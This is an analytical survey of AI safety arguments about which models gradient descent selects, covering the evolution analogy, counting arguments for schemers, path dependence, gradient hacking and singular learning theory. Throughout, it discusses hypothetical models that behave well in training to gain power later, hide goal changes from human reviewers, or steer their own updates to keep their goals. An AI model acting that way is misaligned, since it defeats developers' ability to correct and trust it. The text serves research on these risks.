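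Gradient descent moves one model along a path rather than drawing many finished models and keeping the top scorers, so it may never come near a flaw in the evaluation. But it sometimes does, as when an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle endlessly and collect points instead of finishing the race. Supporting the argument requires evidence that training reaches such flaws, and does so more often as optimisation gets stronger.

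The evidence on stopping early is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that language models with a lower training loss were usually more broadly misaligned, which supports the call for a limit. But on the Waterbirds photographs, stopping early helped the worst-off group only when the loss already protected that group, and hurt it badly when training minimized the average loss.

The proposed remedies are to stop training early or to use a smaller model, which would deliberately increase the optimisation error or the approximation error. This is consistent, because Maier and colleagues attribute the danger to misspecification and limited data, and say that the other two errors leave the objective unchanged. But it means that the argument depends little on the failure to reach the optimum. Another remedy for limited data is more varied data.

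Maier and colleagues support their fifth premise partly with the 2021 theorem about optimal policies, although their first premise is that training doesn't produce optimal models. The version of the theorem for retargetable processes would fit better, but then they would have to show that training general-purpose AI is retargetable in the required sense.

If developers can't locate the breaking point in advance, they can't tell whether a particular limit lies before or after it. They could instead watch for it during training by having people judge samples of the model's behaviour, and stop when the judgements get worse while the reward still rises. Maier and colleagues would reply that a capable agent might hide the change until it was too late. That is a serious reason for caution, but it depends on how capable and deceptive the agent is, not on the unavoidable errors their argument starts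 from.

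## Safety arguments about which solution training picks

Other AI safety arguments start from the premise that many models can reach a low loss, without assuming that training finds the best one. Their claim that gradient descent will produce a particular kind of model depends on the implicit bias of training.

### The evolution argument

In an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training hard on an exact loss doesn't create a mind that keeps pursuing that loss in new environments. His main example is human evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for one simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives. Yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraceptives. Yudkowsky expects something similar from gradient descent, because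 a limited search will find models that score well for other reasons before it finds one that has the loss as its goal.

Yudkowsky explains why a model's abilities might carry over to new situations better than its goals. Training corrects a wrong belief because it leads to wrong predictions, which raise the loss, but a wrong goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training never raises the loss. He expects the mismatch to appear late, after a jump in ability, much as humans, whom evolution had selected for reproducing, invented contraception long after they became intelligent.

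Alex Turner agrees that a loss doesn't automatically become the model's goal, but he thinks evolution is a poor guide to what goal the model will learn. A person's values develop within one lifetime, as reward and prediction drive many small changes to the brain. This resembles the training of a neural network more closely than natural selection does, and it has happened billions of times. Turner argues that in nearly every way that brains differ from neural networks, evolution differs from neural networks even more.

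Turner also denies that goals generally tend to fail in new situations. Suppose a model comes to value bananas early in training. As it grows more capable, it has a reason to keep that value, because losing it would mean fewer bananas. If it later turns out to value fruit in general, training gave it the wrong value from the start. Turner doesn't consider this an airtight argument for safety. It also offers little comfort if the early value is wrong, because the model would have the same reason to protect that value.

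Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent isn't like evolution. Natural selection responds to how many descendants a whole organism leaves, whereas a gradient contains a separate correction for every parameter. He answered that evolution deserves a lot of weight because it is our only example of an optimisation process producing general intelligence. But one example can't establish how often a result occurs. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a critique of the later case made by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, objects that their analogy with evolution isn't a testable theory. This criticism has some force, because Yudkowsky expects many of the problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, so good behaviour in present models would be little evidence against his view.

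Evolution is decent evidence that a learner can score well without adopting the score as its goal, but it doesn't show which goals a trained network will have instead.

### Counting schemers

One attempt to fill this gap is to count the possibilities. A *schemer* is a model that behaves well in training as a strategy, so that it can gain power and pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith examined the arguments for expecting schemers in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), and Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote two versions of the counting argument from it:

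- In the strict version, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more schemers that earn a high reward, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one.
- In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward. Without a further reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

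Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing, though he admits that it is "not especially principled".

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody of this argument, which leads to the false conclusion that training should nearly always produce a network that memorises its data. Such a network can do anything on new data, so there are far more memorising networks than networks that generalise. For example, adding two single digits gives 100 possible questions and 19 possible answers. If the training set contains 60 of the questions, about 10⁵¹ functions answer all 60 correctly, but only one of them also answers the other 40 correctly. A function drawn at random from them would get about 5% of the unseen questions right. But in an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, networks trained on 992 of the 100 million four-digit addition problems did generalise to new ones.

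Networks that generalize badly can exist even when ordinary training doesn't produce them. Belrose and Pope describe classifiers that other researchers trained with an extra reward for errors on held-out data. The classifiers fitted nearly all their training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD passed close to such networks but ended at a network that scored 98.5%.

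Their diagnosis is that counting relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how we describe the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is:

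- 1/3, if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random;
- 1/2, if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it;
- 1/4, if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

Each method of calculating a probability for a random chord assumes that some quantity is equally likely to take any value. Choosing between the methods requires knowing how the chord is drawn. Similarly, choosing how to count possible goals requires knowing how training selects one.

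For some simple models, we know which solution training picks. The margin theorems cover linear classifiers, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes a similar result for linear regression, where SGD finds the solution with the smallest norm even when infinitely many others fit the data equally well.

### Counting parameter settings instead

Several readers of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that the parody fails if we count parameter settings instead of functions. A simple function needs few parameters and leaves the rest free, so many settings compute it. A network would need about 14,000 bits to memorise 992 sums, and probably far fewer to store a rule for addition. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks generalise.

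A schemer avoids this penalty because it doesn't have to store the training answers. It works out what its trainers want and does it, so almost any long-term goal is compatible with perfect behaviour in training. One reader therefore considers the counting argument and the argument from simplicity to be two forms of the same argument.

An invented example shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose that a model is a string of bits, 10 of which specify its goal, and that training picks at random among the strings that behave well in training. An honest model needs exactly the intended goal, while a schemer can have any of the other 1,023. But scheming may also take extra machinery, for recognising training and planning around it. Every bit that this machinery uses is a bit that an honest model could leave free, so it halves the number of schemers for each honest model:

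| Extra bits needed for scheming | Schemers per honest model | Chance of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The result depends on two numbers that nobody has measured, and a modest change in either moves it from nearly certain to nearly impossible. Defenders of the argument put the second number close to zero, because a powerful AI would need to plan and understand its situation anyway. One of them concedes that deception also takes more computation, since the model must keep track of both the truth and its story. Schemers become less likely if training penalises long computations.

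Another reader doubts that counting possible solutions tells us anything once they are weighted unequally, and cites the CoinRun agents. Changing a few training levels corrected these agents, although a vast number of strange policies would also have fitted the altered levels. Defenders of the counting argument reply that the agents were far too simple to scheme. Both points seem right, so CoinRun provides evidence about ordinary misgeneralisation but very little about scheming.

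A similar exchange followed *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. One commenter argued that, of all the weight settings that would make an enormous transformer superintelligent, only a vanishing fraction would make it friendly. The reply was that, of all the DNA sequences that could build an animal as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The commenter accepted that most of the work lies in estimating how training changes the initial odds, and guessed that the chance of friendliness might end up at around 50%.

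Belrose and Pope's criticism refutes the strict version but is weaker against the hazy one, which requires only a substantial probability of scheming. They go much further when they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". They base this partly on the known tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs do. A schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But language models often change their answer when a single word in the question changes. Belrose and Pope also say that deep learning is strongly biased towards generalising as people want. Emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code made some models hostile in general, is an exception.

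### Does the order of learning matter?

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, ask whether we can predict the final model without following the training run. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. If it is high, what the network learns early shapes everything that follows, and small changes to the procedure can alter how the model behaves on new data. If it is low, different runs arrive at much the same model, whatever order they learned things in. They describe observations that would tell the two apart:

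| Observation | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run with other seeds | Models differ | Models agree |
| Copying the recipe with small changes | Can alter behaviour on new data | Alters little |
| Inspecting the model halfway through | Predicts the final model | Late changes can make the result obsolete |
| Adding a few corrective examples early | Lasting effect | Effect disappears |
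| Following circuits, the parts of a network that do particular jobs | Early circuits survive | Better circuits replace them |
| Forecasting the result | Requires going through training step by step | A fixed measure, such as simplicity, is enough |

If training is highly path dependent, the chance of getting a deceptive model depends on what the model learns first. If it understands what its trainers want before it has any long-term goals, training can still give it goals based on that understanding. If it first acquires a lasting wrong goal and learns that it is in training, it may behave well strategically, leaving training nothing to correct. Developers could look for the wrong goal halfway through and intervene, but a training process that worked at one company might fail at another that copied it imperfectly.

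With low path dependence, every company that uses a similar training recipe would get a similar result, which is reassuring if that result is an honest model and disastrous if it isn't. Checks during training would be less useful, because new general-purpose circuits could form late and remove a safety property that had seemed stable. But researchers could estimate the chance of deception by comparing finished models, as proponents of the counting argument try to do.

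Experiments on this question need to compare how trained networks behave, especially on inputs unlike the training data. Comparing parameters isn't enough, because different parameter settings can compute the same function. For example, the minima of the network u·v·x all compute the same function.

Hebbar and Hubinger don't say which case is more realistic. One reader objects that the answer probably depends on the training process, so developers could choose a process with this in mind. Readers cite evidence on both sides. *Induction heads*, the attention heads that help a transformer continue repeated text, form at about the same point in training across many model sizes, which suggests low path dependence. Fine-tuning results that vary with the random seed, like those for RoBERTa-large, suggest high path dependence.

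Hebbar and Hubinger also leave open whether agreement between runs occurs alongside unreliable mid-training checks. The two need not occur together, since every run might learn the same thing early and keep it. Deception is also hard to test for directly, because a deceptive model would pass ordinary behavioural tests. Researchers have to study visible substitutes, such as whether a network learned a rule or memorised examples, and assume that deception would follow the same pattern.

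### Hills that trap a run

A run's own movement through the landscape might also strengthen structure that nobody intended. The blog post *Tessellating Hills* (2020) calls such self-reinforcing patterns "demons" and tries to produce one with ordinary gradient descent and a little noise. Its loss has the form

L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ·sⱼ(x),

where ε is a small number, j runs from 1 to 16, and each sⱼ is a fixed pattern of hills made from a few random sine waves. The first term rewards increasing x₀. The second adds the hills, and pattern j gets steeper as xⱼ grows.

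The run started with every coordinate at zero. For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. Then some of the hills began to push the run sideways in directions that made those hills steeper, and several coordinates grew quickly. From about step 4,000, the run was stuck in a local valley. The slope of the loss in the x₀ direction is −1 plus the slope of the hills. If ε were 0.01 and a pattern had a slope of 1, that pattern alone would cancel the pull on x₀ once its xⱼ reached 100.

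This is an optimisation failure, because the loss would have been −x₀ and could have decreased without bound if the other coordinates had stayed at zero.

The post's author admits that the model is contrived, since the feedback is built into the formula, and that it doesn't show how common such patterns are in real networks. Readers questioned whether the patterns had competed. One reproduced the trap with a single pattern and suggested that the run gets caught on the first ridge that slants across its path. Another used 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps, and the run again seemed to be heading for a minimum. The experiment shows that gradient descent can strengthen what ends up trapping it, even when no part of the system is pursuing a goal.

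### Could a model steer its own training?

In *gradient hacking*, a model would deliberately behave in ways that make gradient updates preserve its goals. Beren Millidge argues in Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) that this is nearly impossible when a network learns from a fixed set of examples.

Suppose one part of a network spoils the output of another. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for every parameter involved and changes them all at once. It weakens the harmful part, the signals that feed it and its connection to the rest of the network, and it makes the other part less sensitive to the harmful one. If the harmful part has strength h and the loss is ½h², a learning rate of 0.1 removes 10% of the remaining strength at every step, leaving about 0.003% after 100 steps.

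The harmful part also can't protect itself by having lowered the loss earlier, because gradient descent doesn't take past reductions into account. Making the loss jump if the part is weakened doesn't work either, because the gradient measures only the slope at the current point. If the loss would jump as soon as h fell below 0.5, gradient descent would still push h below 0.5 and then reduce the loss from there. Adam does keep a record of past gradients, but only of their sizes and directions, so the record offers the harmful part little protection.

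This also weakens the evolution argument. Millidge points out that genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, accept any change that improves the total score, so a harmful feature can survive if a useful one comes with it. Gradient descent adjusts the two separately, which makes a harmful feature less likely to survive this way.

Actual training departs from this ideal in several ways that Millidge lists:

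- Engineers cap very large gradients. If the cap limits each change to 0.001, a weight of 100 would take 100,000 steps to remove.
- A batch averages over many examples, so harm on some could cancel against gains on others.
- In a very flat part of the landscape, a harmful structure might survive an entire run.
- Some networks contain stop-gradients, as SimSiam does, which block the correction.

Developers can detect most of these weaknesses without understanding the network's internals, for example by recording which gradients reach the cap. Cancellation within a batch would be much harder to notice.

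Reinforcement learning is a larger exception because the model's actions influence what data it trains on next, as with Turner's agent that deliberately avoids the blueberry maze. This matters more now that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train agents. Millidge formed his view partly by trying and failing to build gradient hackers by hand, though he says the failure could reflect a lack of imagination.

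His argument also applies only to structures that raise the training loss. A schemer that answers every training example correctly doesn't raise the loss, so gradient descent has no error to correct and the schemer doesn't need to hack anything. Only other pressures, such as a bias towards simpler networks, would then work against the schemer.

### When a worse model is more likely

*Singular learning theory* gives a more exact way to weigh simplicity against fit. It describes Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to all parameter settings and updates them with data, rather than a single training run. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use the theory to argue that training might favour a simple but misaligned model even when the aligned one has the lowest loss.

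For a region of parameter settings around a solution, the theory gives approximately

score = n·ℓ + λ·log n,

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ is the average loss of the solution and λ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. The region with the lower score is more probable. A broad, flat valley has a small λ because many settings in it work almost equally well. Suppose that the loss near a solution is w² in one valley and w⁴ in another. The settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a strip 0.02 wide in the first and 0.2 wide in the second. The values of λ are ½ and ¼.

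Now compare a simple solution with a loss of 0.11 and λ = 10 with a complex one that has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 30:

| Examples n | Score of the simple solution | Score of the complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 179 | 307 | simple |
| 10,000 | 1,192 | 1,276 | simple |
| 100,000 | 11,115 | 10,345 | complex |

The two models are equally probable at about 19,800 examples. The penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the penalty for complexity grows only with log n, so enough data always favours the better fit. With fewer examples than that, the worse-fitting model is more probable, even though the loss is well specified in the strict sense.

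Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that the complex solution could represent the intended values, with their exceptions and fine distinctions, and the simple one a shortcut that agrees with those values on most training examples. This is the most careful form of the counting argument, because λ measures how much room each solution occupies in parameter space.

This theory may not carry over to practice, because SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameter settings that are most probable under Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, but cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that SGD can behave similarly to Bayesian learning. In those experiments, small transformers first approached a simpler solution and later moved to a more complex one, as if training for more steps were like training on more examples. The simpler solution generalised and the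 more complex one memorised. Whether a preference for simplicity helps or harms depends on whether the intended behaviour is the simpler one.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Not knowing which solutions the optimiser favours weakens confident predictions of both doom and safety. Yudkowsky thinks that a powerful AI built with present techniques would almost certainly kill everyone. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less. Each estimate requires knowing which of many low-loss models training would select. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* questions certainty on either side about future systems' motives.

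Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a schemer is 90% if the biases of training favour scheming and 0.1% if they work against it. Someone who gives each possibility equal weight should put the overall chance at 45%. An estimate above 85% requires at least 94% confidence that the biases favour scheming, and an estimate below 1% requires at least 99% confidence that they don't, so both estimates are about equally sensitive to doubt about the biases.

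A more moderate claim, such as an estimate above 5%, needs only about 6% confidence that the biases favour scheming, so we can justify saying the risk is too high to ignore even if we know little about those biases. Claiming that a system is safe enough to release requires much more knowledge if the standard is a very low chance of catastrophe. This difference comes from the standard of proof and doesn't make catastrophe more probable.

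One commenter on the 2026 post asked whether, by the same reasoning, we should be equally unsure if a superintelligence would spend its time building anime characters. We shouldn't be, because any possibility needs some argument for it before we assign it even 6%. There is an argument for scheming, since good behaviour in training would serve many different long-term goals, but nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such goals and the planning needed to pursue them. An optimist can reasonably give scheming less than 6% on those grounds, but would need evidence about the biases of training to justify going below 1%.

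The evidence is also better for predicting how a model will behave in everyday use than for predicting whether it would seize power. Belrose and Pope cite a finding by Miller and colleagues that performance on training data predicts performance on new data well, even when the new data look fairly different. Optimists can therefore make everyday predictions without a theory of the optimiser. Those measurements don't cover situations in which a model could seize power, because developers can't safely reproduce them. Developers also can't tell from good test scores whether a model would seize power, because a schemer would try to score as well as an honest model.
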